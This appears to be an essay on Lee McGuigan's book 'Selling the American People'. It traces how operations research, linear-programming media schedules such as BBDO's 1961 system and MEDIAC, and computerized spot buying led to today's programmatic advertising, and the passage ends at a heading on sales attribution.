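# Lee McGuigan's "Selling the American People": Optimization and the Origins of Advertising Technology

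## The book and the advertising trade it studies

*Selling the American People*, by Lee McGuigan, is a history of how American advertising came to rely on data, computers and mathematical models. MIT Press published it in July 2023 in the Distribution Matters series, and it is available in paperback and as a free electronic edition. McGuigan argues that the aims of today's online advertising, and much of the sales talk around it, are decades older than the internet. Advertising agencies began using computers in the 1950s, along with operations research, a mathematical approach to decisions that grew out of the Second World War.

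McGuigan is an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media's page *Lee McGuigan* lists his field as the history and political economy of advertising, media and information technology. He has studied this subject since his master's thesis at the University of Western Ontario, *Commodity Audience, Commodity Everything* (2011), which was about attempts to let cable viewers buy products through the remote control. His 2018 doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication has the same main title as the book. McGuigan (2018) described the project in the abstract as "the history of a future imagined by advertisers", which also describes the book well. Much of what the advertisers imagined didn't work when they first tried it. McGuigan told Fast Company, in *Adtech's surveillance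 ambitions are decades in the making*, that the story is largely one of failures and of an industry that persisted despite them.

McGuigan asks where adtech came from. Adtech, short for advertising technology, means the systems, firms, data and people that automate the buying, targeting and measuring of ads. In particular, McGuigan asks how specialists in data processing and management science gained so much influence over advertising and media, and how their ambitions shaped the technology.

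McGuigan's book has two parts. Part I opens with a chapter on current advertising technology (adtech), which Hessler (2024), in a review of *Selling the American People*, recommends for undergraduate courses. It then goes back to the advertising trade's early habits of calculation and traces how management techniques moved "from the Military to Madison Avenue", as a chapter title puts it. Part II, "An Archaeology of Affordances", gives a chapter each to automated buying, individual targeting, instant purchase and proof that an ad produced a sale. An affordance is a capability that a technology offers its users, or that they hope it will offer, and the book treats the hoped-for capabilities as just as important as the actual ones.

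Descriptions of the book disagree about how far back its story goes. The publisher's summary traces data-driven surveillance to the 1950s. Meyers (2024), in a review of *Selling the American People*, points to 1915, when McGuigan begins tracing the growth of research departments in agencies, and Hessler goes back to the late 1800s. These accounts are largely compatible. McGuigan gives a chapter to market research and the counting of readers, which are old practices, but the project of using a computer and a model to work out the best way to spend an advertising budget dates from the decades after the war.

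The book's title comes from an article about a speech by a television executive in the 1950s. The executive was talking about television's power to persuade viewers to buy advertisers' products. McGuigan explained in an Annenberg School for Communication Q&A, also called *Selling the American People*, that he liked the phrase because it can mean selling things to the American people or selling the American people to somebody else. A commercial broadcaster is involved in both. A soap company pays it to deliver viewers because the company expects some of them to buy soap. But the broadcaster gets its money once the advertiser believes the audience is worth having, whether or not anyone buys the soap.

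### How a programmatic ad reaches the screen

In a passage that Meyers quotes, McGuigan defines adtech broadly as "an intimidating but often clumsy assemblage" that includes databases, code, metrics, high- and low-paid workers, technical standards, professional loyalties and claims to expertise. Hessler quotes a narrower definition from later in the book, "a collection of classification and decision systems" that run on proprietary data, algorithms and software. An engineer would probably prefer the narrow definition, but the broad one suits a historian better because it covers both the model and the presentation that persuades a client to trust it.

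Programmatic advertising is the part of adtech in which software buys and sells ad space, often by auction while a page loads. Khamis dates the term to around 2005. When someone opens a newspaper article on a phone, for example, the page arrives with an empty rectangle containing code that calls the newspaper's ad server, the program that decides what goes there. The ad server checks whether the newspaper has already promised the space to an advertiser under a direct deal. If it hasn't, the server can offer the space to outside buyers through a supply-side platform, software that sells on a publisher's behalf.

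An ad exchange, the marketplace where the automated buyers and sellers meet, then sends out a bid request, a short message describing what is for sale: the address of the page, the size of the rectangle, the type of phone, a rough location and, where the seller has one, an identifier for the reader. The identifier might come from a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser, or from the phone's own advertising ID. It greatly affects the price because a buyer can use it to look the reader up in records of earlier browsing and shopping. Without it, the buyer knows little more than that someone is reading this article.

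On the other side, demand-side platforms bid for advertisers and their agencies. Each platform has a fraction of a second to decide how much a single showing of an ad, called an impression, is worth. In the simplest version, the software multiplies the estimated chance that the reader will buy by the value of a sale. Suppose a shoe company makes $40 on a pair, and a model estimates that this reader has a 1 in 10,000 chance of buying after seeing the ad. The impression is worth $40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4 cents. Advertisers quote prices per thousand impressions, so the bid is $4. But some readers would have bought the shoes anyway, so the company should pay only for the *extra* chance of a sale that the ad creates, which is much harder to estimate.

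The exchange usually picks the highest bidder. In a first-price auction, the winner pays what it bid. In a second-price auction, which many exchanges used to run, the winner pays roughly the second-highest bid. The phone then fetches the winning ad from a server and displays it, typically before the reader has finished the headline.

Code in the ad immediately records that it loaded, and other code may check whether the ad was ever actually on the screen. Any tap is recorded too. If the reader buys shoes two days later, a tag on the shop's website can report the purchase, and another system looks for an earlier impression with a matching identifier so that it can credit an ad with the sale. This is called attribution. The result goes back into the model, which adjusts its next bid slightly.

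On the open web, a different company may handle each of these stages and take a share of the money before it reaches the newspaper. On Google's search pages or on Facebook, one company owns the space, runs the auction, holds the data and reports the results. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Guide to Advertising Technology* describes the open-web version as an interconnected system of software, servers, agencies and data markets, and notes that advertising still supports most news production.

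Very little of this technology could have existed in 1955, but advertising agencies were already making the decisions it automates. They had to choose where an ad would run, guess who would see it, agree on a price and later justify the spending to the client.

### The 15 percent commission

That person worked for an advertising agency. Formally, the newspaper paid the agency, even though the agency was buying space for its client. A federal antitrust judgment from the Department of Justice defines the commission as an "amount allowed by media to advertising agencies". When a client bought $100 of newspaper space, the agency billed the client $100, sent $85 to the newspaper and kept $15. White, in *Paying the ad agency*, expresses the same 15 percent commission as 17.65 percent of what the newspaper received, since 15 ÷ 85 = 0.1765.

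The commission arrangement made more sense when it began. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Long History of Middlemen Earning a Lucrative, Fixed Commission* summarizes research by the economists Sharon Horsky and Robert Zeithammer, who trace it to the 1840s. Advertising agents then worked for newspapers, selling space to local businesses, and commission is an ordinary way to pay salesmen. Around the 1880s, as national brands grew, the agents began buying space for advertisers instead, but they were still paid by commission.

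An agency paid by commission earned less when it saved its client money. Suppose a client plans to spend $100,000 and the agency finds a way to reach the same people for $80,000. The client saves $20,000, but the agency's 15 percent commission drops from $15,000 to $12,000, even though it did extra work. A media textbook from Macmillan concludes that agencies had little reason to buy fewer ads for their clients. High spending also brought prestige, because the trade measured an agency's size by its annual billings, as Meyers notes in *Advertisers and American Broadcasting* (2021).

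This made it hard for clients to tell good advice from bad. An agency that recommended a bigger budget or a more expensive medium might be right, but it would have had a reason to recommend it either way. In McGuigan's account, as Meyers's review presents it, clients came to suspect that media buying served the agencies first, and the agencies responded with quantitative measures. A recommendation backed by audience figures and costs looks less self-interested than a buyer's opinion. McGuigan told the Annenberg School for Communication that advertisers and agencies have long used data to guide their decisions and also "to tell authoritative stories about those decisions". The same figures could serve both purposes, so it is hard to know how much of any given calculation was planning and how much was self-defense.

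For a long time, clients had few alternatives to paying the standard commission. Under the trade's "recognition system", publishers' associations approved certain agencies and made it hard for others to do business. Time's *The Press Promise Kept* reported that the Justice Department had filed a complaint alleging a conspiracy to fix commissions at 15 percent and deny credit to unrecognized agencies. The defendants included a newspaper association with 801 members and an agency association with 311. A consent decree followed in 1956, but Broadcasting Telecasting's *ANA Delegates Anticipate Continuation of 15% Fee* (1956) found that major advertisers still expected to pay about 15 percent for a long time. They saw little prospect of a price war among agencies, though they saw agencies broadening their marketing services.

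When the agencies in McGuigan's history were adopting computers, custom kept their prices roughly fixed, so they had to compete on something else. Horsky and Zeithammer emphasize creative ideas, which agencies pitched to clients in contests. Better calculation could plausibly have helped win clients too, but this link between fixed fees and computers is inferred from the timing.

The commission can't fully explain the demand for numbers, because that demand continued after the commission declined. The decline came in the 1990s, when specialist firms separated media buying from ad making. In surveys by the Association of National Advertisers, the share of agencies paid on billings fell from 61 percent in 1994 to 10 percent by 2003. A client who pays a flat fee still wants to know whether the ads work, and the firms that stand between advertiser and publisher today still have to justify the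 money they keep.

### Media departments and the critics of advertising

Meyers complains that scholars too often treat advertising as a set of cultural artifacts, especially print ads, and credits McGuigan with filling a large gap by writing about media departments, the offices that chose and bought advertising space and time. McGuigan focuses on these departments because he wants to explain the origins of advertising technology. In an automated auction for ad space on a newspaper's page, the ad, such as a picture of a shoe, is already on a server, and the software only has to determine who will see it, where and at what price. Copywriters and art directors made few of the earlier decisions of this kind.

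It also follows from a theory about what commercial media sell. Dallas Smythe, a Canadian political economist, argued in the 1970s that a commercial broadcaster's main product is the audience, whose attention it sells to advertisers, and that programs serve to attract that audience. He called this product the audience commodity and said critics had missed it because they had spent too long on the messages in the media. McGuigan used the idea in his master's thesis and co-edited a book on it, *The Audience Commodity in a Digital Age* (2014).

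One difficulty with the idea is that an audience can't be handed over like a physical good, since viewers may be out of the room when an ad runs. McGuigan's thesis deals with this by distinguishing the predicted, measured and actual audiences. With the shoe ad, the company bids on a prediction about the reader and later receives a measurement, but the actual reader may never have looked at the ad.

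Smythe's theory explains why attention has a price. Oscar Gandy and Joseph Turow, two American communication scholars, were more concerned with why some people's attention has a higher price than others'. Gandy wrote about the "panoptic sort", his name for the use of personal data to rank people by their value to institutions. Turow wrote about marketers who divide the public into segments and treat each one differently. McGuigan learned directly from both, as Turow supervised his dissertation and Gandy sat on the committee.

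The book belongs to a tradition that regards advertising-funded media as a problem. People in the industry point out that selling attention pays for news and entertainment that audiences get free or cheaply. They have a point, and nothing in the history of media buying refutes it. But one can accept it and still ask how selling attention came to depend on so much information about consumers.

Critics now often discuss that dependence as "surveillance capitalism", business built on collecting data about people's behavior to predict and influence it. Meyers credits the idea to Sherry Turkle, a scholar of people's relationships with computers, apparently by mistake. The term is associated with Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff's account centers on Google in the early 2000s, about half a century after the agencies in McGuigan's history began using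 computers.

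## Optimization: how mathematical planning entered advertising agencies

Advertising agencies counted audiences long before they had computers. McGuigan traces this practice from 1915 and calls its growth the industry's "calculative evolution". A bureau had opened in 1914 to audit newspaper and magazine circulation, so advertisers no longer had to rely on publishers' own sales figures. Radio ratings followed in the 1930s. In 1938 Life magazine set off a wave of studies that counted a magazine's readers, who usually outnumber its buyers.

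McGuigan chose a phrase that describes an industry becoming calculating in character. Hessler points out that he could have written "an evolution in calculation" instead, and takes him to mean that the wish to be rational changed advertising more than any actual success at being rational did.

An agency planner might know the circulation of thirteen magazines and the ratings of forty programs and still have no systematic method for using those figures to decide what ads to buy. After the Second World War, a new kind of expert offered to supply such a method.

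### Wartime mathematics and television budgets

Operations research uses mathematical models for optimization, which means finding the choice that scores highest on a stated measure within stated limits. During World War II, scientists used it on military questions such as how large a ship convoy should be. Management science applies much the same methods to business. McGuigan treats the two together as OR/MS, which he calls "a mathematical science of optimization" in a passage that Meyers quotes. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Management Science* traces the field back to Frederick Taylor, who promoted scientific management in the early twentieth century, but notes that some people date its beginning to the war.

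The wartime experts then moved into companies. McGuigan told Fast Company that they "wanted to flex their muscles" and made impressive-sounding claims about the efficiencies they could deliver. Some had good reason for confidence. The mathematician Abraham Charnes and the economist William Cooper, who later advocated the method in advertising, had used it in the early 1950s to plan the blending of aviation gasoline.

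Television gave agencies a problem that seemed suited to mathematical planning. Under the older system, one advertiser rented a time period and controlled the program in it, as General Electric did with *General Electric Theater*. In the 1950s and 1960s, broadcasters moved to selling one-minute units to several advertisers within a program that none of them controlled. Agencies now had to make many small decisions instead of one big decision about a show, and Meyers describes them hiring "math men" and buying computers to cope. The number of possible schedules grows very fast as the number of possible purchases increases. With a yes or no decision on each of 47 purchases, there are about 140 trillion schedules.

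### A worked media schedule

Linear programming is a method for maximizing a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums. An invented example with two options shows how it works. An agency has $100,000 to spend on television spots and magazine pages:

| | Television spot | Magazine page |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Likely buyers reached | 200,000 | 400,000 |
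| Most the agency can buy | 20 | 5 |
| Likely buyers per dollar | 40 | 50 |
| People per dollar | 200 | 100 |

If the agency buys T spots and M pages, the ads produce 200,000T + 400,000M exposures to likely buyers, where an exposure is one person having one chance to see the ad. A client that wants to reach likely buyers needs the agency to maximize this total. The cost in dollars, 5,000T + 8,000M, can't exceed 100,000, and the agency can buy at most 20 spots and 5 pages. Pages produce more of these exposures per dollar, so the agency buys all five for $40,000 and spends the remaining $60,000 on 12 spots. The schedule produces 4.4 million exposures to likely buyers.

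Now suppose the client wants to reach as many people as possible, whoever they are. Spots are twice as good as pages on that measure, so the best schedule is 20 spots and no pages. It produces 20 million exposures, against 16 million for the first schedule, but only 4 million of them are to likely buyers. Each schedule is optimal for the goal the client set.

A client could also compromise and count each unlikely buyer as some fraction, w, of a likely one. A spot then earns 40 + 160w points per dollar and a page earns 50 + 50w. These are equal when w is 1/11, or about 9 percent. So a client who sets w at 8 percent should buy five magazine pages, while one who sets it at 10 percent should buy none. Probably no one could know w precisely enough to choose between them.

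Nobody can do this by hand with dozens of options and limits. The standard computer procedure, the simplex method, starts at one extreme combination of purchases and keeps moving to a better neighboring one until there is none.

### BBDO's computer schedule

On November 16, 1961, the agency Batten, Barton, Durstine & Osborn (BBDO) presented a linear programming method for media schedules to a packed session of an advertising conference in New York. Charnes and Cooper, who were on the program that day, traced linear programming to the military in the Second World War, so Meyers gives BBDO too much credit in writing that the agency "developed" it. The computing firm C-E-I-R supplied the speaker who explained the calculations. BBDO's contribution was to translate a media planner's job into equations, and it offered the result to every other agency.

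Its demonstration used a real food account with a $4 million budget. The target market was 13.3 million families who used a lot of the product, and BBDO grouped them by county size, family size, income and age. The media department listed 47 options, including color magazine pages, radio spots and network television. For each option, the analysts estimated how much of the audience matched the target market.

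BBDO then multiplied the audience figure by a quality score. About a dozen people, including media planners, account managers and the client, rated each option out of ten for factors such as print quality and editorial atmosphere, ignoring cost and audience size. BBDO called the result "Rated Exposure", and the computer maximized it.

The computer also had to work within two kinds of restrictions. Some were facts, such as a weekly magazine having only 52 issues a year. Others were preferences, such as buying center spreads because, in the words of David Learner of BBDO's research department, "it has always been done." In the demonstration, the client required that at least $2.1 million, more than half the budget, go to three groups of media.

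The computer selected five of the 47 options and gave the schedule a score of 3,731.45. One option, which BBDO disguised as "X6", appeared 624 times, the maximum allowed, and supplied 81 percent of the score. Another appeared once, because there was just enough money left for it. C-E-I-R's Milton Godfrey conceded that a single ad didn't necessarily make a practical schedule and suggested that a planner drop it or move some money around.

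The two decimal places in 3,731.45 imply more precision than a number built on marks out of ten can support. The computer also calculated how firmly the data supported each choice, which was more useful. For example, the client had insisted on at least two ads in one magazine, and each lowered the schedule's score by 17.11 points. The magazine's rating would have had to more than double before the program bought extra ads there, so ordinary errors couldn't explain the result. Another required purchase came within 7 percent of being chosen on merit, which was within the likely error of the audience measurements. A planner could use figures like these to show a client how much a favorite magazine was lowering the schedule's score.

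The speakers were fairly open about the method's weak points. Learner said it assumed that people who resembled heavy users of the product actually were heavy users, and called this "open to serious question". Darrell Lucas, a marketing professor at New York University, told the conference that the approach was "infiltrated with a lot of guessing". He still thought it was an advance, because planners had always made these guesses and would now have to write them down.

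BBDO also reassured its own staff. Its president, Charles Brower, said the method gave a media man "a power shovel instead of a spade". Sponsor (1962), a trade magazine for broadcast advertisers, reported from the agency's 140-person media department that the computer would "only abet" the media man and not abolish the job. But Mike Donovan, a BBDO media manager, told Sponsor he doubted that computers would make television and radio spots easier to buy, though they might speed things up.

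BBDO soon had competition. Harvey recalls in *In Praise of Business Optimization* that agencies raced to announce similar systems, including Young & Rubicam's High Assay, but that such innovations took hold slowly. The Simulmatics Corporation, which had simulated voters for John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, sold a service called Media-Mix. It estimated how many people a proposed schedule would reach and how often, and left the choice of schedule to the planner. Broadcasting Telecasting (1963) reported a top price of $7,000 for one schedule over a year, although Simulmatics was about to cut its rates. Media-Mix's radio data covered 98 counties, with actual ratings for 58 and estimates for the other 40.

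### The tenth exposure

The most serious technical flaw in BBDO's method was its assumption of linearity. The 624th use of X6 added 4.85 points to the score, as much as the first, but someone who has seen an ad nine times probably gets less from the tenth showing than from the first. Lucas acknowledged at the conference that this was "not the real world", since the calculation gave every exposure the same value whether it reached a new person or the same person again.

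The invented schedule shows how much diminishing returns can matter. Suppose the same million people watch every spot, the same 800,000 read every page, nobody does both, and each exposure is worth half as much to a person as the one before. The twentieth spot is then worth about as much as showing the ad for the first time to two people. The linear rule chose 20 spots because they gave the largest total audience. With diminishing returns, that schedule scores about 2 million, more than 40 percent below the 3.55 million or so for 12 spots and five pages.

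Limits on how much the agency could buy in each medium hide some of this. When the client wanted to reach likely buyers, the linear solution was 12 spots and five pages. That is still the best schedule after the correction, but only because the agency couldn't buy more than five pages. A planner could prevent absurd schedules by adding restrictions, but the more restrictions a planner has to add, the less of the schedule is determined by the computer.

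Researchers began testing and repairing the method within a few years. In *Media Selection by Linear Programming* (1965), Brown and Warshaw showed how to allow for a nonlinear response while still using a version of the simplex method. The usual technique is to treat the first few spots as one product and the next few as another, less valuable one. The program selects the more valuable spots first, so its results reflect diminishing returns. This works well for repeated ads in one medium, but it doesn't by itself account for people who see both the television spot and the magazine page.

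In *An Exploration of Linear Programming in Media Selection*, which first appeared in 1966, Bass and Lonsdale used actual data for an oral hygiene product to examine how the results changed with different audience weights and restrictions. These were the two places where BBDO's planners had used their own judgment. If changing the weights or restrictions changes the schedule, then much of the result depends on the planners' judgment, even with a good algorithm.

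John Little of MIT and Leonard Lodish of the University of Pennsylvania made a more thorough attempt with MEDIAC, a system they described in a 1967 working paper. They made three main changes in the published version, *A Media Planning Calculus* (1969).

MEDIAC accounted for forgetting. A person's retained exposure in a given month is some fraction of last month's level, plus any new exposures. If people keep half, four exposures in January leave two in February and one in March. This makes timing matter, which it didn't in BBDO's demonstration. The response rises with retained exposure, but by less each time, so running all the ads in January is wasteful. MEDIAC also used data on how far the audiences of different media overlapped. It added up the response over market segments and time periods, giving more weight to segments with greater sales potential.

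Third, Little and Lodish replaced linear programming with a step-by-step search. The program starts with any schedule, adds ads that bring a large response per dollar and deletes ads that bring little, until it can't find an improvement within the budget. Starting from 20 spots in the invented example, it would delete the nearly worthless last two, use the $10,000 saved to buy a first page, and continue until it had five pages and 12 spots. The search is a heuristic, meaning that it usually finds a good schedule but doesn't guarantee the best one. Linear programming does guarantee the best schedule, but only under a cruder model of the audience, so giving up the guarantee for a better model seems like the right choice.

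A planner could type in the data at a remote terminal, and the computing cost a fraction of one percent of the advertising it scheduled. *A Media Planning Calculus* reports improvements over previous schedules of between 5 and more than 20 percent, "as calculated by the model from the user's input data". The people who made the old schedules weren't trying to maximize MEDIAC's formula, but their schedules were scored by it. The search can also start with the old schedule and keep only changes that raise the score, so the new schedule is unlikely to score lower. The gains show that the search found higher-scoring schedules. To find out whether those schedules sold more, an advertiser would have had to run old and new ones in comparable cities and count the sales.

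The formula also needed a curve for how people respond to repetition, and nobody had a general one. *Behavioral Measurement for Marketing Models*, a later review of laboratory and field research, found that the curve's shape varied with the product, the audience, and the ad's format and color. Putting measured curves into MEDIAC changed its output. *Effective Frequency* (Naples, 1979) still listed the relationship between the number of exposures and a consumer's purchases among the industry's research priorities, 18 years after BBDO's demonstration.

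### Optimization as an ideology

McGuigan argues more broadly that optimization was an ideology as well as a technique. According to the publisher's summary, computerization blended science, technology and habits of calculation into "an ideology of optimization". An ideology here is a set of beliefs that makes one way of running a business seem obviously right and gives authority to the people who use its terms. If McGuigan is correct, that authority shouldn't have depended much on whether the optimizing worked. In Hessler's summary of the argument, the dream of optimization came before any machine that could fulfill it and survived when the machines fell short.

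Clark Wilson, BBDO's head of research, complained at a 1961 conference that for every pound of real operations research in advertising, there had been "a ton of speeches and papers" by outsiders saying the industry should use more of it. Agencies announced systems for finding the best advertising schedule without knowing what a second exposure to an ad was worth. In 1963, BBDO vice president John Tyson told Chicago broadcasters that linear programming would force the industry to work out the relative values of daytime and nighttime ads or of different commercial lengths. He added that many people had strong opinions about this but "you find nobody who knows," according to Broadcasting Telecasting.

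The calculations also helped agencies sell. Meyers notes that optimization could convince clients to buy more airtime, which mattered to agencies that depended on commission. Lucas said the vague values in media planning had been "both our weakness and our protection". Planners who never stated a number couldn't be shown to have got it wrong. But a computed maximum also protects planners, because a client who disputes it has to challenge the mathematics.

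Other evidence fits less well. The BBDO speakers admitted their guesses in public and said that people should make the final decision, which one would not expect from true believers. The field also corrected itself, roughly as ordinary applied science does. Critics found the problem with repetition, and within eight years a new model dealt with much of it.

There is also some doubt about how much authority optimization had. McGuigan titles two chapters *Optimization Takes Command*. *The Rise of Management Science in Advertising*, an article from the mid-1960s, would support that title, since it describes mathematical programming and simulation as "everyday production and research tools" in the industry. But the article's own title suggests some enthusiasm for the cause. *Perspectives on MS Applications*, a later piece in a management science journal, takes nearly the opposite view. It warns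 colleagues against preaching optimization for its own sake, since "Management didn't buy it the first time around", in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The warning concerns business in general, so advertising may have been an exception. Little, who had helped build MEDIAC, was also cautious. *Models and Managers* (Little, 1969) starts from the premise that a model probably *won't* help a manager unless it meets certain requirements.

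Two kinds of evidence would count strongly against McGuigan. The first is sales experiments in which optimized schedules clearly beat the old ones, since agencies would then have had a plain commercial reason to adopt them. The second is records of agencies dropping the models and their language once the results disappointed. BBDO's score and MEDIAC's gains don't provide either kind. As things stand, McGuigan seems right that agencies prized optimization as an aim and a sales argument well before they could do it properly. It is harder to believe that optimization *commanded* the business in the 1960s, given how many decisions BBDO's planners and clients made before the computer started.

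The models gave agencies a continuing reason to want more data about people. Godfrey said that only the available information limited the mathematics, and that monthly or regional audience figures would let the computer schedule by month or region. Tyson expected the machines to force broadcasters to supply more uniform data. *Sponsor* described BBDO's buyers admiring a new audience survey from Salt Lake City, paid for by the local stations, that sorted viewers by sex, age, education and income. Lucas raised the opposite possibility, that the calculations might show the industry had been spending too much on precise measurement. In the passages that reviewers quote, McGuigan focuses more on the demand for data, arguing that OR/MS "prefigure[d]" a culture of advertising oriented toward "surveillance, profiling, and discrimination". A program that maximizes exposures to likely buyers needs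 a way to identify them, and in 1961 BBDO could only infer who they were from things like family size and county.

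## Four capabilities marketers wanted: automation, individual targeting, instant purchase and proof of sales

The second half of McGuigan's book covers the four capabilities, and Hessler lists McGuigan's names for them: programmability (automated buying), addressability (different ads for different people), shoppability (buying straight from the screen) and accountability (measuring what the ads achieved). The title of that half includes the word "archaeology" because McGuigan searches for each capability in older media.

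The four capabilities were parts of one ambition. *The Productive Capacity of Commercial Television* (McGuigan, 2017) describes the television industry's dream of "advanced advertising". It would combine the reach of a television commercial with the precision of direct marketing, in which a company mails offers to named people and counts the replies.

One risk of this method is that anyone who searches the past for forerunners of a current technology will find some. McGuigan thinks a business that sells attention and tries to influence buyers will keep wanting the same things, so similar ideas can return without anyone handing them down. He doesn't claim that today's companies knowingly copied the old plans, and he told Fast Company that he sensed little awareness of the history among them.

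### Computers in spot television

Spot television means buying advertising time station by station instead of across a whole network. It suited companies that sold in only some cities, but it took a lot of work. Suppose a coffee company wanted to advertise in 40 cities. Its agency's timebuyer had to request the "avails", or unsold slots, in each one. The request went to a station representative, a firm that sold time to national advertisers for many local stations. Its salesman looked up the open slots, audience figures and rates, then searched for a combination that reached the right viewers at an acceptable cost per thousand. By the time the buyer chose, another advertiser might have taken the slot. After the order came a contract, an entry in the station's daily log, a bill and often a dispute over the bill.

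Sponsor (1960) described how the station representative firm Blair tracked available advertising slots by hand. Blair printed lists of them for 45 television salesmen in 11 offices and threw the lists out whenever new ratings arrived. It estimated that its teletype operator had handled 15,000 messages about changes alone in one year, using about 85 miles of paper. Some timebuyers avoided spot advertising because of this "blizzard of paperwork", as Sponsor called it.

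Computers took over the paperwork first. Young & Rubicam finished installing a Univac in New York in the spring of 1960, and Sponsor reported that the agency expected the computer to prepare insertion orders (the instructions to run an ad), cost estimates and contracts. A television station in Springfield, Massachusetts, used another Univac to produce its daily log in minutes, a job that had taken four or five people three or four hours. The time the station spent on billing fell from two or three days to a couple of hours. Sponsor (1961) reported that an executive at the agency Benton & Bowles imagined stations and agencies exchanging tapes and cards instead of invoices, and that by late 1961 two rival companies were offering centralized billing for spot advertising.

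Computers then moved into selling. In June 1964 Sponsor described a system at the rep firm H-R that would find available slots, write the contract and update the list of remaining slots. H-R budgeted $250,000 for the first year and $200,000 a year after that. H-R's Avery Gibson said a purchase took about two days from request to confirmation and that the computer could cut this to hours. But Gibson expected little further gain from the faster IBM 360, because people would still need time to decide.

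That limit also helps explain why two accounts give different dates. McGuigan (2019), in *Automating the audience commodity*, an article on the ancestry of programmatic advertising, traces data processing in spot television to the 1950s, while Meyers, reviewing the book, places the automation of spot buying in the 1970s. They seem to mean different stages. Data processing entered the business in the 1950s, and by 1960 computers were handling orders and bills at some agencies and stations. During the 1960s reps and large agencies added searches for slots and analysis of proposed purchases. Such processing became normal in the 1970s. MediaPost's *Why Madison Avenue's Technological Past Still Is Its Prologue* says that Donovan Data Systems, founded in 1967, came to process most of the world's biggest agencies' data in that decade, from media buys to payroll.

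None of this was programmatic advertising in the current sense, where software decides what to buy. In 1966, Timebuyer, a magazine for people who bought broadcast time, asked agencies how they used their computers. None of the nine it described used one to choose stations. Compton used its computers mainly for accounting. Leo Burnett used a computer to set spot budgets for each market but thought computers would not select stations until the distant future. At Young & Rubicam, the computer could quickly estimate how many people a proposed purchase would reach and how often, but the timebuyer still picked the slots.

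The data was one reason for caution. When a timebuyer asked for New York programs that reached children aged 6 to 11, the survey results showed them as avid watchers of the *Late Late Show*. Another search found five-year-olds staying up for Johnny Carson. Survey firms were also dividing their samples into more and more groups, and small groups make strange results more likely. Nielsen's basic market report now had 20 demographic categories. Mort Keshin, the media head at Lennen & Newell, said there was "nowhere near enough information" to justify planning media by computer.

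People in the trade also disagreed about the computer depending on what they stood to gain or lose, a subject Hessler singles out in McGuigan's chapter. Managers liked the savings and speed, and several agency heads went to computer school. But a vice president of the Katz Agency, a rep firm, complained that many agencies still called the elevator their most important machine, because it brought their people to work. Salesmen could expect to spend less time with rate books and more with clients. Some broadcasters worried about who would decide what went into the machine. Melvin Goldberg of Blair, quoted in Sponsor (1964), said the problem was "not to fight the computer, but to guide it" and wanted stations to have a say in what information it held. Stations had good reason to care, since a buyer searching by computer won't see any strengths missing from the database.

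A subway ad had shown creative staff an electronic circuit and asked what they would do when it learned their job. Timebuyer reassured them that no computer would write a brilliant commercial. Timebuyers got similar reassurance, though the details were less comforting. William Salkind of Kenyon & Eckhardt told Sponsor in 1960 that a buyer faced with hundreds of stations need only set a method for selecting them, and "the machine will bat it out for him." The buyer would still use judgment to set the method, but one person's method could do the work of many buyers.

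In 1966, James Rupp of Cox Broadcasting predicted that a "computer network" would eventually connect stations, reps, agencies and advertisers, the closest thing in this material to a modern ad exchange. Cox was considering leased wires between its own stations and perhaps to the other parties. The plan included no auction and no way to recognize a viewer, but it already aimed for a direct electronic link between buyer and seller. McGuigan argues in a 2019 article that automated ad technology grew gradually out of efforts to coordinate and speed up transactions, and the trade press of the 1960s supports that well.

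### Different ads for neighbors

On television, addressability means showing different ads in the same slot to different households. *To Each Their Own Ad* (2019), an essay about the audience-measurement company Nielsen, points out that the advertiser really targets what its stored data indicates about a household, which may be wrong.

From the 1980s, large cable companies invested in what they called addressable systems, which connected each set-top box to a central computer with a database of subscribers. McGuigan told Fast Company that the original purpose was to let the company switch on a movie channel from the office when a customer ordered it, instead of sending a truck. But some people soon saw that a computer that could distinguish between houses could also send them different commercials.

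The main obstacle was bandwidth, the amount of information the cable could carry at once. A cable system of that period generally sent the same channels to every house, and each box picked out the one the viewer wanted. Unlocking a channel took only a tiny instruction, but a commercial is thirty seconds of video and fills a channel for as long as it runs. To show two neighbors different ads in the same break, the system had to carry both ads at once and switch each box to the right one.

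Suppose a cable system has room for 60 channels, and 20 of them go to a commercial break at once. Showing four versions of the ad on each of those 20 would take three extra channels apiece, or 60 in all, which is the system's entire capacity. A personal ad for every house would take a channel per house. So cable companies could technically target ads this way, as McGuigan says, but not on a useful scale.

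Streaming removes this problem because each household receives its own copy of the video. According to *To Each Their Own Ad*, early trials of addressable television took place in 2003, and by 2019 about 40 percent of ad-supported television was addressable. Very little of that was on ordinary scheduled channels. Even where addressable television works, the box or account usually identifies a household and doesn't show whether a parent or a child is watching.

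McGuigan thinks the cable industry's talk in these years shaped the thinking behind internet advertising. It may have, and the cable trade was discussing individual ads before the web existed. But a web server responds to each visitor separately, so people building websites could easily have had the idea on their own.

### From Macy's to Rachel's sweater

Of the four capabilities, shoppability has the oldest broadcast example. Meyers, citing the book, notes that the department store Macy's had a "teleshopping" program in 1944, when only a few thousand American homes had a television set. Channels such as QVC and the Home Shopping Network later built a business on programs that existed to sell things, and plenty of viewers ordered by phone.

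In the 1990s, marketers had a more ambitious plan to let viewers buy things they noticed in ordinary entertainment, such as a character's clothes. Miller (2008), in *Jennifer Aniston*, reports that the trade called this the "Jennifer Aniston sweater theory", after the actress who played Rachel in *Friends*. A viewer who liked Rachel's sweater could click on it to buy it.

To sell that sweater, someone had to record its brand and when it appeared on screen. A shop had to keep it in stock in the right sizes, perhaps for years of reruns. The viewer's remote had to be able to send an order back up the cable, and the cable company needed a way to charge for it. Then the network, the cable company and the shop had to agree on how to split the money. Miller said in 2008 that everyone loved the idea but the technology never materialized.

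Three years later, McGuigan wrote in his master's thesis that interactive television now appeared "technologically and economically viable" and that the industry was fast approaching its old ambition of "turning TV sets into cash registers". Although he was studying the industry critically, he found its forecasts fairly convincing, which helps explain how the idea survived so many disappointments.

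Hessler sees the television plans as a precursor of influencer marketing on social media, where people do buy what they see someone wearing. A phone is much better suited to this than a television was, because it has a touchscreen, often stores a payment card, and usually has only one person looking at it.

Interactive shopping also appealed to the industry because, as the thesis points out, it would let companies monitor consumers as well as tempt them. If a household saw an ad and ordered through the same box, the cable company would have a record of both.

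### Which sales did the ad cause?

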